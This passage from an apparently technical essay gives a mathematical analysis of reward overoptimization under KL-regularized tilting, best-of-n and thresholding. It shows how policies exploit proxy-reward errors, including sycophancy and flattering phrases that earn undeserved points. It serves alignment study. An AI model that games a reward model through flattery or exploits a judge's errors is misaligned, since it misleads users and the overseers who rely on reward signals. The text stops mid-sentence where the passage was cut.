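A sample from the base policy tests the slope only over the rewards that policy usually produces. In the example, the highest proxy reward among 1,000 base-policy outputs averages about 7.25, and about nine in ten outputs of the optimized policy at β = 0.5 score higher.

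Suppose the line holds up to a proxy reward of 7.25 and outputs above this level have an average true value of zero. About one base-policy output in 1,700 is above this level, so 1,000 labels would probably include at most one such output, and the fitted slope would still be close to 0.2. But the true gain at β = 0.5 would be about 0.14 instead of 2. Manheim and Garrabrant call this *extremal* Goodhart, in which selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. They distinguish a change of regime, as in this example, from a case where the relationship is a curve that looks straight over the observed range and the model is too simple to capture it. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate.

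Calibration helps by keeping most of the policy's outputs within the range the labels cover, an effect the formulas don't include. Raising β from 0.5 to 2.5, as λ = 0.2 requires, lowers the policy's mean proxy reward from 10 to 2, so only about 1% of its outputs score above 7.25.

A developer who wants to go further needs labels on outputs with higher rewards. These labels are also more informative if the expected true value is linear in the proxy reward. Fifty outputs from the policy at β = 0.5 determine λ about as precisely as 1,000 from the base policy, because outputs with a proxy reward around 10 have much more leverage on the slope. If the relationship is not linear, the average true value of those fifty outputs will be well away from the predicted 2. The drawback is that the developer has to train the policy before sampling from it.

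Dandapanthula and colleagues propose *envelope sampling* to choose which outputs to label before the final round of optimization. The method starts from a policy already optimized against the current proxy and gives extra weight to its rarer outputs. In theory, it weights each output by the highest probability that any policy optimized for a reward close to the current proxy would give it. The method assumes that the true reward is one of these nearby rewards, which the researchers concede is usually impossible to verify.

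They calculate how many labels their model with rare bad outputs would need if each label corrected only the output it was attached to. Take 1,000 distinct bad outputs with a combined base probability of 1 percent, each overrated as before. At β = 0.1, their theorem implies that even after 180,000 labels on base-policy samples, the resulting policy would return bad outputs more than 70 percent of the time, with 95 percent confidence. About 20,000 envelope samples would be enough to find and correct every bad output with the same confidence. A real reward model generalizes from its labels, so these numbers are a worst case. In their experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the optimized models still exploited the judge's errors after it was recalibrated on base-policy samples, but did so less after it was recalibrated on envelope samples.

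## Which other light-tailed errors let true value keep rising?

The Gaussian is one of many distributions whose upper tail falls faster than every exponential. If value and error are independent and both have tails this light, weakening the KL penalty always raises the mean true value. The exact shapes of the two distributions don't change this, but they strongly affect how much of the proxy gain is true value and how much KL divergence it requires.

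### Tails lighter than every exponential

The upper tail of X is *super-exponentially light* if exp(cx) · P(X > x) tends to zero as x grows, for every positive c. A tail that falls like exp(−x) does not qualify, because the condition fails at c = 2. The condition is equivalent to exp(θX) having a finite mean for every positive θ, which is required for tilting X at every β.

To prove this, write M(θ) for the mean of exp(θX), and suppose first that M(θ) is finite for every positive θ. Whenever X exceeds x, exp(θX) exceeds exp(θx), so

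P(X > x) ≤ M(θ) exp(−θx).

Setting θ = c + 1 gives exp(cx) · P(X > x) ≤ M(c + 1) exp(−x), which tends to zero. For the converse, fix θ and suppose that the tail is super-exponentially light. Then there is a constant C such that P(X > x) ≤ C exp(−(θ + 1)x) for all x ≥ 0, and integrating over the tail gives

M(θ) ≤ 1 + θ ∫ exp(θx) P(X > x) dx ≤ 1 + θC,

with the integral running from zero to infinity. The lower tail plays no part, because exp(θX) is less than one whenever X is negative.

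Bounded errors let true value keep rising, as Gaussian errors do. *Exponential tilting of subweibull distributions* (Townes, 2024) sorts distributions by the power q for which the tail falls at least as fast as exp(−ax^q) for some positive a. An exponential has q = 1 and a Gaussian has q = 2. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events, has a tail lighter than any exponential but heavier than exp(−ax^q) for every q above one.

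Townes also proves that tilting preserves this kind of light tail. A developer can therefore use an optimized policy as the new base policy and optimize the same reward again. Rounds of strength θ₁ and θ₂ have the same effect as a single round of strength θ₁ + θ₂. With an exponential tail exp(−cx), a round of strength θ leaves a heavier tail, exp(−(c − θ)x), so each round lowers the limit on the strength of the next.

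### Why true value rises at every strength

The first and second derivatives of the cumulant generating function ψ(θ) = log M(θ) are the mean and variance of X after tilting.

Write ψ_V, ψ_X and ψ_U for the functions belonging to value, error and proxy reward. Independence gives ψ_U = ψ_V + ψ_X. As in the Gaussian case, each variable undergoes its own tilt, and

true gain = ψ_V′(θ), rise in the mean error = ψ_X′(θ).

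The slope of the true gain is ψ_V″(θ), the variance of V after tilting, which is positive at every θ unless V is constant. So overoptimization, in which true value falls while proxy reward still rises, can't happen here.

The divergence splits in the same way. Both Dymetman and Dong et al. derive K = θψ_U′(θ) − ψ_U(θ), and substituting ψ_V + ψ_X for ψ_U gives one term for the value and one for the error. Each term is a KL divergence, so neither can be negative.

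### Does it rise without limit?

Theorem 4 of Kwa and colleagues shows that the mean true value of the optimal policy tends to infinity as β tends to zero, rather than leveling off, if V and X are both light-tailed, V has no upper bound and U has a continuous distribution. Independence isn't mentioned in the formal statement, but it is in the heading above it and in the paper's discussion of limitations.

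The factorization gives a short proof. Pick any level c that V reaches with some positive probability p under the base policy. The outputs at or above that level contribute at least p exp(θc) to the mean of exp(θV), so

ψ_V(θ) ≥ θc − log(1/p).

The value's share of the divergence, θψ_V′(θ) − ψ_V(θ), is not negative, so ψ_V′(θ) is at least ψ_V(θ)/θ. Putting the two inequalities together,

true gain ≥ c − β log(1/p).

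As β tends to zero, the right side tends to c, and when V is unbounded we can choose c as large as we like. The bound doesn't depend on the error. We can also use it to work out how small β has to be. If one output in a million reaches quality c, then log(1/p) is 13.8, and with β = 0.01 the average quality is at least c − 0.14.

Dymetman uses the same kind of lower bound to prove that, when the tilt exists at every strength, it can give the reward any mean strictly between its lowest and highest values. Applied to V, this means that for any true gain short of the maximum, there is a β that attains it.

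This proof is safer than the one Kwa and colleagues give. They split the outputs at the median proxy reward, and their last step assumes that half the mean of V is infinite in the limit, which is what they set out to prove. The factorization also shows that U need not be continuous.

The theorem needs a stronger condition than light tails. Kwa and colleagues call a distribution heavy-tailed if exp(tx) · P(X > x) tends to infinity for every positive t, so exponential tails count as light. *Tail asymptotics of light-tailed Weibull-like sums* (Asmussen, Hashorva and colleagues, 2017) describes the exponential as the borderline between light and heavy. With an exponential tail, there is no optimal policy below some β, so the limit as β goes to 0 is undefined. For example, let V be Gaussian with variance 1 and let X be an exponential variable with mean 1, shifted to have mean zero. As β falls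 towards 1, the proxy gain goes to infinity but the true gain only approaches 1, and at β = 1 there is no optimum.

The limit therefore requires both V and X to have upper tails lighter than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues impose a condition this strong on the error in a companion theorem about keeping only outputs above a reward threshold. For rewards with heavier tails, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with the Rényi divergence. The optimum then reweights outputs by a truncated power of the reward instead of an exponential.

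### How fast does the error grow?

The mean error under tilting depends on how quickly the tail thins. Suppose the density of X falls like exp(−h(x)), where h is convex. The tilted density is proportional to exp(θx − h(x)), which peaks where h′(x) = θ. For large θ the tilted mean is usually close to this peak, so we can find how it grows with θ by solving h′(x) = θ.

For h(x) = x^p/p the solution is x = θ^(1/(p−1)). It grows linearly in θ for a Gaussian (p = 2), more slowly for larger p, and faster for p between 1 and 2. *On perpetuities with light tails* (2017) restates a theorem of Kasahara that gives the precise link between the tail and the cumulant generating function for non-negative variables whose tail exponent grows roughly like x^p with p > 1.

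The table compares several errors when V is Gaussian with variance 1. All entries describe the leading behaviour under strong optimization.

| Upper tail of the error | Mean error | Real fraction | True gain at divergence K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | levels off | tends to 1 | √(2K) |
| Logarithm of an exponential variable | log θ | tends to 1 | √(2K) |
| Density proportional to exp(−x⁴/4) | θ^(1/3) | tends to 1 | √(2K) |
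| Gaussian with variance 1 | θ | 0.5 | √K |
| Density proportional to exp(−\|x\|^1.5/1.5) | θ² | tends to 0 | (1.5K)^(1/3) |
| Poisson | exp(θ) | tends to 0 | log K |

The logarithm of an exponential variable has an extremely light upper tail, exp(−exp(x)). When θ is a whole number, its mean rises by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/θ, which is only 2.28 at θ = 5. At the other end of the table, there is no fastest growth rate for the mean error. If h(x) grows like x log log x, the tail is still lighter than every exponential, but the mean error grows roughly like exp(exp(θ)).

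When V is Gaussian and the error has lighter-than-Gaussian tails, the true gain eventually approaches √(2K), the gain from a perfect proxy. If the error's tails are heavier than Gaussian instead, the error eventually accounts for nearly all of the proxy gain and nearly all of the KL.

A heuristic from Asmussen and colleagues shows the same pattern in individual outputs. When the sum of two independent light-tailed variables is very large, the most likely split is where both tails thin at the same proportional rate. Both variables are therefore large, whereas a large sum of heavy-tailed variables typically comes from one extreme term and one ordinary one. If V is Gaussian and the error has exponent 1.5, the expected true value of an output grows like the square root of its proxy reward, so a proxy reward a hundred times higher means an expected true value only about ten times higher. If the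 error is also Gaussian, the expected true value grows linearly with proxy reward.

If the value and error tails have the same exponent p, the real fraction tends to a constant, which equals the variance ratio only when p = 2. In Asmussen and colleagues' formula, each variable's share is proportional to its scale raised to the power p/(p − 1). If the error has the same shape as the value but twice the scale, the variance ratio is 0.2. As optimization gets stronger, the real fraction then tends to 0.28 if p = 4 and to 0.11 if p = 1.5.

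### A Poisson error

Suppose a reward model adds one undeserved point for every flattering phrase in an answer. The number of such phrases in the base policy's answers is Poisson with mean 1, independent of the answer's quality. The error X is this number minus 1, so it has mean zero and variance 1. Let the true value V be Gaussian, also with variance 1.

The base policy produces n phrases with probability proportional to 1/n!. Tilting multiplies this by exp(θn), which gives another Poisson distribution, with mean exp(θ). So the mean error rises by exp(θ) − 1. Its variance also grows to exp(θ), unlike that of a Gaussian. The cumulant generating function is ψ_X(θ) = exp(θ) − 1 − θ, and the divergence is

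K = θ²/2 + (θ − 1) exp(θ) + 1,

where the first term comes from the value and the rest from the error.

| θ = 1/β | True gain | Rise in mean error | Real fraction | K (nats) | K with a Gaussian error of variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.7 | 0.37 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 19.1 | 0.14 | 45.7 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 147.4 | 0.03 | 607 | 25 |

With the Poisson error, a true gain of 5 requires a KL divergence K of about 607 nats, compared with 25 nats for a Gaussian error of the same variance. At K = 25 nats, the true gain with the Poisson error would be about 2.6. The true gain never stops rising as K grows, but for large K it is only about log K. Doubling K from 607 to 1,214 nats would add less than 0.6.

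The proxy reward rises throughout and has gained 152 at 607 nats, whereas the square-root law gives a gain of 49 for a Gaussian reward with the same variance. Mroueh has a bound that allows for this difference. If the reward's cumulant generating function is at most σ²θ²/(2(1 − cθ)) for θ between zero and 1/c, the proxy gain is at most σ√(2K) + cK. This reward meets that condition with σ² = 2 and c = 1/3, so its gain at 607 nats can't exceed 252. A proxy reward that climbs faster than the square root of K therefore indicates a tail heavier than Gaussian, though it could be the tail of V or of X.

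A limit on answer length would probably prevent the outcome in the last row of the table. At θ = 5 the average answer contains 148 flattering phrases, a count that a Poisson variable with mean 1 reaches about once in 10²⁵⁹ draws. But even at θ = 3, where the average is 20 phrases, six sevenths of the proxy gain is already error.

### Bounded value and bounded error

True value often has a maximum. Suppose the base policy answers a question correctly half the time, and V is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The tilted mean of V is then tanh θ, which approaches 1. With an independent Gaussian error of variance 1, the true gain is 0.76 at θ = 1 and 0.995 at θ = 3. Raising θ from 3 to 5 adds less than 0.005 to the true gain and 2 to the mean error, and raises the divergence from about 5 nats to about 13.

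El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Bounded value with an independent light-tailed error fits the weak form. The policy keeps nearly all its true value, but the developer can no longer learn anything about quality from the rising proxy reward. The strong form would require some dependence between value and error, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) finds that both this dependence and the tails matter.

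If instead the error is bounded above and V is not, the mean error can't rise past the error's maximum, while the true gain has no limit, so the real fraction tends to 1. Reversing the sign of the Poisson error gives an example. The reward model now deducts an undeserved point for every technical term, and the error is 1 minus the number of terms, which never exceeds 1. With V Gaussian as before, the real fraction is 0.61, 0.76 and 0.83 at θ = 1, 3 and 5. A true gain of 5 requires a KL divergence of 13.5 nats, only slightly more than the 12.5 nats required with a perfect proxy.

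Both Poisson errors have mean zero and variance 1 and are equally far from Gaussian. The two reward models therefore have the same mean squared error over the base policy's outputs, but at θ = 5 the resulting losses differ by a factor of 45. Undeserved deductions make the policy avoid some good answers, which it can replace with similar ones, while undeserved bonuses make it favor answers that have accumulated many of them.

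If V and X are both bounded, the true gain and the mean error both level off, and the real fraction tends to max V / (max V + max X).

### The variance ratio as a first approximation

Under weak optimization all these cases look alike. For small θ, the slope of a cumulant generating function is

ψ′(θ) = σ²θ + κθ²/2 + …,

where κ is the third central moment, the mean cube of the deviation from the mean. It is positive for a distribution with a longer upper tail and zero for a symmetric one. Dividing the series for V by the series for U gives

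real fraction ≈ λ + θ[(1 − λ)κ_V − λκ_X]/(2σ_U²),

where λ = σ_V²/σ_U² is the variance ratio, as before. So λ is the first-order answer for any independent light-tailed pair, exponential tails included, provided that these moments exist. The first correction depends on skewness. A long upper tail in the value raises the real fraction and a long upper tail in the error lowers it.

In the Poisson example λ = 0.5, κ_V = 0 and κ_X = 1, so the approximation is 0.5 − θ/8. At θ = 0.1 this gives 0.4875, and the exact value is 0.4874. At θ = 1 it gives 0.375, and the exact value is 0.368. At θ = 5 it gives −0.125, which implies a negative true gain, but the true gain is 5. Reversing the sign of the error changes the approximation to 0.5 + θ/8. If both distributions are symmetric, there is no correction of this order, and the next one depends on the fourth moments.

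A developer can estimate the variances and third moments from labelled samples of the base policy, so the correction is an easy way to check whether the Gaussian answer is about to fail. It can't detect errors too rare to appear in those samples.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows how such rare cases can reverse a prediction made at weak optimization. For small θ, training makes a behaviour more common if answers with the behaviour have a higher average reward than the rest. In general, it does so if they have a higher mean of exp(θ · reward), which becomes more sensitive to the upper tail as θ grows. In the paper's example, every answer with the behaviour has reward 1, while the others have reward 0 except for a small fraction η with reward R. If η = 1 percent and R = 5, the average rewards are 1 and 0.05, so weak optimization makes the behaviour more common. But once θ exceeds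 about 1.04, the rare answers with reward 5 give the answers without the behaviour the higher mean of exp(θ · reward), and the behaviour becomes less common than it was under the base policy.

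## Does the result survive other ways of optimizing?

*Best-of-n* optimizes a proxy reward without training, by drawing n outputs from the base policy and returning the one with the highest proxy reward. Thresholding returns only outputs that score above a chosen cutoff. When value and error are independent and Gaussian, both methods have exactly the same real fraction λ as tilting. Training with a KL penalty is riskier because it produces a policy near the optimum π⋆ rather than π⋆ itself, and such a policy can come close to the best attainable objective and still miss much of the true gain.

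### Selecting by proxy reward alone

Suppose a method multiplies each output's base probability by a factor w(u) that depends only on the output's proxy reward u. Tilting, best-of-n and thresholding all do this.

| Method | Factor w(u) |
|---|---|
| Tilting | exp(u/β)/Z |
| Best-of-n | n F(u)^(n−1) |
| Threshold at t | 1/P(U ≥ t) if u ≥ t, otherwise 0 |

Here F(u) is the probability that one base-policy output scores below u. An output has n chances to appear in the sample, and it is selected if the other n − 1 draws all score lower.

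As with tilting, none of these factors changes the mix of good and bad outputs at a given proxy reward. So in the independent Gaussian case, where E[V | U] = λU, the true gain is λ times the proxy gain for any function w.

If E[V | U] is a curve instead of a line, two methods with the same proxy gain can have different true gains, because they spread their outputs differently around the same average. Tilting a Gaussian policy leaves the standard deviation of its proxy rewards at σ_U, while best-of-n with n = 1,000 reduces it to about 0.35σ_U. Best-of-n therefore tends to do better when the curve flattens or turns down at high proxy rewards.

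*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) studies *soft best-of-n*, which draws n outputs and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(U/β). As β approaches zero it becomes best-of-n, and as n grows with β fixed it approaches the tilted policy. The paper reports that this smoothing reduces the damage from errors in the reward, especially when the proxy is poor. That benefit must come from errors that aren't independent and Gaussian. With independent Gaussian errors, smoothing lowers the proxy gain and the true gain in the same proportion at a given n, because soft best-of-n, like best-of-n, selects by proxy reward alone.

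### The arithmetic of best-of-n

The KL divergence of best-of-n does not depend on the shape of the reward distribution, provided that it is continuous. Let p = F(U) be an output's rank among base-policy outputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the base policy p is uniform, and after selection its density is np^(n−1). Therefore

K = ∫ np^(n−1) log(np^(n−1)) dp = log n − (n − 1)/n,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. Mroueh reaches the same formula by converting the rewards to exponential variables. According to Aminian and colleagues, an earlier proof by Beirami and colleagues required a finite set of outputs, each with its own reward, and Mroueh relaxed the requirement that no two outputs share a reward.

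When the same reward can appear twice in a sample, the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. For example, the plain, careful and flashy answers from the first section have base probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Best-of-two returns them with probabilities 0.36, 0.45 and 0.19. Its divergence is 0.12 nats, while the formula gives 0.19. As n increases, the formula grows without limit, but the actual divergence never exceeds log 10, or 2.3 nats, which is the divergence of always returning the flashy answer.

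With a Gaussian reward, picking the best of n draws raises the proxy by σ_U times the average maximum of n standard Gaussian draws. For large n this average is close to √(2 log n), which Aouad and colleagues use to show that the method attains the square-root law in the limit. The approximation improves slowly as n grows. At n = 1,000 it gives 3.72, but the exact average is 3.24. The divergence is then 5.9 nats, and tilting at the same divergence gains √(2 · 5.9) = 3.44 standard deviations.

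Best-of-1,000 thus gets 94 percent of the gain from tilting. The figure is 91 percent at n = 2 and 95 percent at n = 10,000. Best-of-n gains less because it can't make any output more than n times as likely as before. It therefore barely favors an output with an exceptionally high reward over one that would already win in most sets of n samples, whereas the tilting factor keeps growing with the reward.

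In the running example (σ_V = 1, σ_X = 2, λ = 0.2), best-of-1,000 has a proxy gain of 7.25 and a true gain of 1.45. Tilting at β = 0.5 has a true gain of 2 at a divergence of 10 nats. Best-of-n would need about 150,000 samples per prompt to match that true gain, and its divergence would be 10.9 nats.

The two policies differ even though their gains are similar. By the shortfall identity, the best-of-1,000 policy is 0.67 nats from the tilted policy with the same K, and at n = 10,000 the distance is 0.81 nats. Aminian and colleagues mention a result that best-of-n approaches the tilted policy as n grows, under certain conditions, but with exactly Gaussian rewards the distance slowly increases.

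Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n for n up to 65,536, with true value independent of error. True value had a standard deviation of 2, and the error usually had a standard deviation of 1. With Gaussian errors, the selected output's true value kept rising with n. If true value is also Gaussian, λ is 0.8 and the formula predicts a true gain of about 7.7 at the largest n. With most of the heavy-tailed error distributions, true value rose at first and then began to fall, usually after n reached a hundred or a thousand.

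### Accepting everything above a threshold

If a threshold accepts a fraction p of the base policy's outputs, each accepted output becomes 1/p times as likely, so K = log(1/p). The table compares the three methods at K = 5.9 nats in the running example.

| Method | Proxy gain in standard deviations | Proxy gain | True gain | Largest factor for any output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the top 0.27 percent | 3.08 | 6.89 | 1.38 | 368 |
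| Best-of-1,000 | 3.24 | 7.25 | 1.45 | 1,000 |
| Tilting at β = 0.65 | 3.44 | 7.69 | 1.54 | no limit |

Thresholding is the least efficient of the three methods because it treats all accepted outputs alike. But in every row, a fifth of the proxy gain is a gain in true reward.

Theorem 6 of Kwa and colleagues covers thresholds without assuming that anything is Gaussian. Suppose that V and X are independent, that V has a finite mean and no upper bound, and that

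P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) → 0 as t → ∞.

Then E[V | U ≥ t] tends to infinity as the threshold t rises.

To see why, we can fix any level c. An output with true value below c passes the threshold only if its error exceeds t − c, while an output with true value above c + 1 passes if its error exceeds t − c − 1. When t is large, the tail condition makes an error above t − c − 1 overwhelmingly more likely than one above t − c, so outputs below c become a negligible share of those accepted. Extremely low true values don't pull the average down either, because even among outputs below c, the better ones are more likely to pass. The average true value of accepted outputs therefore ends up above c, and we can choose c as large as we like.

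Kwa and colleagues say that Theorem 6 generalizes a consequence of the Gaussian identity E[V | U = u] = λu, which Gao and colleagues proved. The identity also gives a rate, because it implies that outputs accepted at threshold t have an average true value of at least λt. Theorem 6 gives no rate, and this average can grow very slowly. With the Poisson error from the previous section (one undeserved point per flattering phrase), a threshold of 150 raises the average true value to only about 5. However, the theorem also covers heavy-tailed V, for which the tilted policy doesn't exist at any β.

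The tail condition is slightly stronger than requiring a tail lighter than every exponential, because it also rules out long gaps in the distribution. Suppose the error before centring takes only the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with probabilities proportional to exp(−x²/10), and V is Gaussian with variance 1. When the threshold equals one of the larger values, nearly every accepted output has an error of exactly that size and needs only a true value above zero to pass. The average true value of accepted outputs is therefore about 0.8 at each of these thresholds. Tilting still gives a true gain of 1/β with this error, by the factorization.

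### A limit on error for every policy

A trained policy can shift probability between two outputs with the same proxy reward, for instance from a careful answer to a flattering one. The rule of λ then no longer applies, but K still limits how far the mean error can rise.

The proof uses the *entropy inequality*, which follows from the shortfall identity with any function f of the outputs in place of U/β. If exp(f) has a finite mean under the base policy, then for any policy π at divergence K,

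mean of f under π ≤ K + log(mean of exp(f) under π0).

Now suppose that the error is sub-Gaussian, so that ψ_X(s) ≤ s²σ_X²/2 for every s. Putting f = sX with s positive and dividing by s gives

mean error under π ≤ K/s + sσ_X²/2.

The right side has its minimum value, σ_X√(2K), at s = √(2K)/σ_X. No policy at divergence K can raise the mean error by more than this, regardless of which algorithm produced the policy or how the error depends on true value.

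Mroueh proved this bound for rewards, and here the error replaces the reward. His version limits falls in the mean as well as rises, and he applies it to both tilting and best-of-n. For best-of-1,000 in the running example, the bound on the rise in mean error is 6.9, and the actual rise is 5.8.

For a Gaussian error, σ_X is the ordinary standard deviation, but for other errors it can be much larger. In the earlier model, where a judge overrates one output in a hundred by 2 points, the error variance is 0.04, but the smallest σ_X² that satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition is about 0.43. At K = 1, a policy can return the overrated outputs 36 percent of the time, which raises the mean error by 0.69. The correct limit on this increase is 0.92, whereas using the ordinary standard deviation would give 0.28, which this policy exceeds.

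In Theorem 2, Kwa and colleagues prove a broader result, but without a formula. For a light-tailed variable, a bound on K implies a bound on the mean, and the mean returns to its base value as K tends to zero. They prove this by showing that tilting raises the mean by a given amount with the smallest K, then arguing by continuity. When exp(sX) has a finite mean for some positive s, the entropy inequality gives an explicit upper bound of (K + ψ_X(s))/s on the mean error. For heavy-tailed errors, they prove in Theorem 1 that no such bound exists, because some policies have an arbitrarily large mean error at an arbitrarily small K.

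The bound limits the harm that errors can do but doesn't guarantee any benefit. For example, any policy that does at least as well as the base policy on the objective J has a proxy gain of at least βK. Its true gain is therefore at least βK − σ_X√(2K), which is never below −σ_X²/(2β). This floor does not require independence. In the running example with β = 0.5, the floor is −4, which rules out a disaster but still allows a serious loss.

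A developer can sometimes infer a real benefit from a run's proxy gain. At 10 nats, the mean error can't rise by more than 8.94, so if the proxy gain is 10, at least 1.06 of it is real. A proxy gain of 8.94 or less at 10 nats doesn't guarantee any real gain, since a policy could reach it by raising error alone.

### When training falls short of the optimum

Such a policy can also score well on the objective. Tilting the base policy by exp(X/β) instead of exp(U/β) raises the mean error by σ_X²/β and leaves mean true value unchanged. The divergence is σ_X²/(2β²), so J = σ_X²/(2β). The best attainable J is σ_U²/(2β), so the policy falls short of the best by a fraction λ. With λ = 0.2, a run could reach 80 percent of the best objective with no gain in true value. This could happen if the features that a reward model scores too highly, such as length or flattery, were easier to learn than quality.

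How much can a smaller shortfall cost? Suppose a policy π falls short of the best J by a fraction f. By the shortfall identity from the first section,

KL(π‖π⋆) = f · σ_U²/(2β²).

Under π⋆, the true value is Gaussian with mean σ_V²/β and standard deviation σ_V. We can therefore apply the sub-Gaussian bound to V with π⋆ in place of the base policy. The mean true value under π differs from σ_V²/β by at most

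σ_V · √(2 · fσ_U²/(2β²)) = σ_Vσ_U√f/β.

Dividing this by the true gain σ_V²/β gives √f · σ_U/σ_V = √(f/λ). With f = 0.05 and λ = 0.2, a policy within 5 percent of the best objective can lose half of the true gain. Guaranteeing 90 percent of the true gain at the same λ would require a shortfall below 0.2 percent. A better proxy loosens this requirement. With λ = 0.8, a 5 percent shortfall can remove at most a quarter of the gain.

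No smaller bound is possible, because some policies lose exactly this much. The table shows four policies at β = 0.5 in the running example.

| Policy | True gain | Rise in mean error | Proxy gain | K (nats) | Objective J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum | 2 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Value tilted at half strength | 1 | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | 4.75 |
| Error tilted at three-quarter strength | 2 | 6 | 8 | 6.5 | 4.75 |
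| Only the error tilted | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 |

Two of these policies have the same objective of 4.75, but one has twice the true gain of the other. A developer can't tell from the objective which kind of shortfall a run has.

Best-of-n is a useful comparison because it also optimizes J imperfectly. At the β for which tilting has the same K, best-of-1,000 falls 11 percent short of the optimum. When λ = 0.2, a shortfall of that size could mean losing up to 76 percent of the true gain, but the actual loss is 6 percent because best-of-n still selects by proxy reward alone.

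For a trained policy, the proxy gain and K together are more informative than J. Let G be the proxy gain, and let W = V − λU be the part of true value that the proxy reward doesn't predict. In the independent Gaussian case W is independent of U and has variance (1 − λ)σ_V². Applying the entropy inequality to a weighted sum of W and U, and choosing the best weights, gives

(true gain − λG)² ≤ (1 − λ)σ_V² · (2K − G²/σ_U²).

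The last factor is zero when the run attains the square-root law G = σ_U√(2K), and the true gain must then be exactly λG. If the run uses more KL than its proxy gain required, the true gain can be higher or lower than λG. The policy that tilts value at half strength has G = 9 and K = 8.5, so its true gain must be between 1.0 and 2.6, and it is 1.0. A run that used 12 nats for the same proxy gain could have a true gain anywhere from −0.7 to 4.3.

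Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare different optimization methods because wasted KL of this kind is common. They point out that a policy can change in ways that increase KL without affecting either the proxy or the true reward, and their reinforcement-learning runs used far more KL than best-of-n did.

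## What happens when the error depends on the true value?

The guarantees for light-tailed errors assume that value and error are independent, and Kwa and colleagues concede that real reward models seem to violate this. For example, a reward model might score right answers fairly consistently and wrong ones erratically, because some wrong answers are persuasive. When the error depends on the true value, a light tail no longer guarantees that true value keeps rising, and even a bounded error can drive true value to its minimum.

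### The covariance rule

Write E_θ, Var_θ and Cov_θ for the mean, variance and covariance under the policy tilted at strength θ = 1/β. This policy gives output y the probability π0(y) exp(θU(y))/Z, where Z also depends on θ. The derivative of log Z is E_θ[U], so as θ increases, the log-probability of y changes at the rate U(y) − E_θ[U]. Outputs with above-average proxy reward become more likely and the rest become less likely. The mean true value therefore changes at the rate

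dE_θ[V]/dθ = E_θ[V(U − E_θ[U])] = Cov_θ(V, U).

Replacing V with U gives the slope of the mean proxy reward, Var_θ(U), which is positive unless all outputs have the same score. Overoptimization therefore begins at the optimization strength where the covariance of V and U turns negative.

The ratio Cov_θ(V, U)/Var_θ(U) is the slope of the regression line of V on U among the current policy's outputs. It is also the share of the next small increase in proxy reward that comes from an increase in true value. In the independent Gaussian case the ratio equals λ at every θ, but in general it changes as the policy changes.

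Since U = V + X, we can also write

Cov_θ(V, U) = Var_θ(V) + Cov_θ(V, X).

Independence makes the last term zero at every θ. True value falls only if the covariance between the error and V is negative and larger in magnitude than the variance of V.

For the plain, careful and flashy answers from the first section, the covariance in the rule is 0.30 under the base policy, 0.12 at β = 1 and −0.10 at β = 0.5. It crosses zero near β = 0.70, where the true gain peaks at about 0.26.

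This suggests that a developer can check a run in progress by having experts label a sample of the current policy's outputs and then estimating the covariance. Estimating it from base-policy outputs gives only the initial slope. The rule describes exact tilting, so a trained policy that differs from the optimum may behave differently.

### Correlated Gaussians

Suppose that V and X are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ. As in the independent case, tilting shifts their means without changing their variances or covariance, so the slope is the same at every θ:

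true gain = (σ_V² + ρσ_Vσ_X)/β,

proxy gain = (σ_V² + σ_X² + 2ρσ_Vσ_X)/β.

The real fraction is the ratio of the two. It is negative when ρ < −σ_V/σ_X, which is possible only if the errors vary more than the true values. In the running example (σ_V = 1, σ_X = 2), the threshold is −0.5.

| Correlation ρ | True gain at β = 1 | Proxy gain at β = 1 | Real fraction | True gain at 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
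| 0.6 | 2.2 | 7.4 | 0.30 | 3.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| −0.25 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.13 | 1.1 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.6 | −0.2 | 2.6 | −0.08 | −0.6 |

In the last row, the reward model tends to score outputs with higher true value slightly lower. With ρ = −0.6, the average error at true value v is −1.2v, so the proxy reward is −0.2v plus noise unrelated to true value. Optimization then lowers true value from the start. A developer could discover this before training, because the correlation between proxy reward and true value is −0.12 under the base policy. About 260 labelled outputs would put the estimated correlation two standard errors below zero.

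*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* derives the same ratio for outputs above a very high threshold. Its lemma assumes that the true value has a larger variance than the error. Under that assumption, the real fraction is always positive and a negative covariance raises it, which the paper describes as an improvement. The lemma covers none of the rows in the table, where the error has the larger variance and a negative covariance lowers the real fraction.

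If the true value and the error are correlated Gaussians, the true gain is linear in both θ and the proxy gain, so it rises forever, stays flat or falls from the start. This model therefore can't explain why the true gain rose and then fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

### Errors that vary more at some levels of quality

Suppose instead that among outputs with true value v, the error is Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ²(v). Value and error are now uncorrelated, because the average error is zero at every level of quality, but they are not independent unless σ²(v) is constant. Averaging the tilting factor over the errors at a given v shows that the tilted density of V is proportional to

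f(v) exp(θv + θ²σ²(v)/2),

where f is its density under the base policy. The term θv favors good outputs, as it would with a perfect reward. The other term favors outputs from the noisiest levels of quality, since more of them have very large positive errors. It grows with the square of θ and eventually outweighs the linear term.

If there are two levels of quality, and the better one has a true value higher by d and an error variance lower by s, tilting changes the log-odds of the better level by θd − θ²s/2. The log-odds peak at θ = d/s and return to their base value at θ = 2d/s. For larger θ, the better level is rarer than it was before optimization.

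The covariance rule describes the same reversal. After tilting, the average error at true value v is θσ²(v), so the slope of the mean true value is

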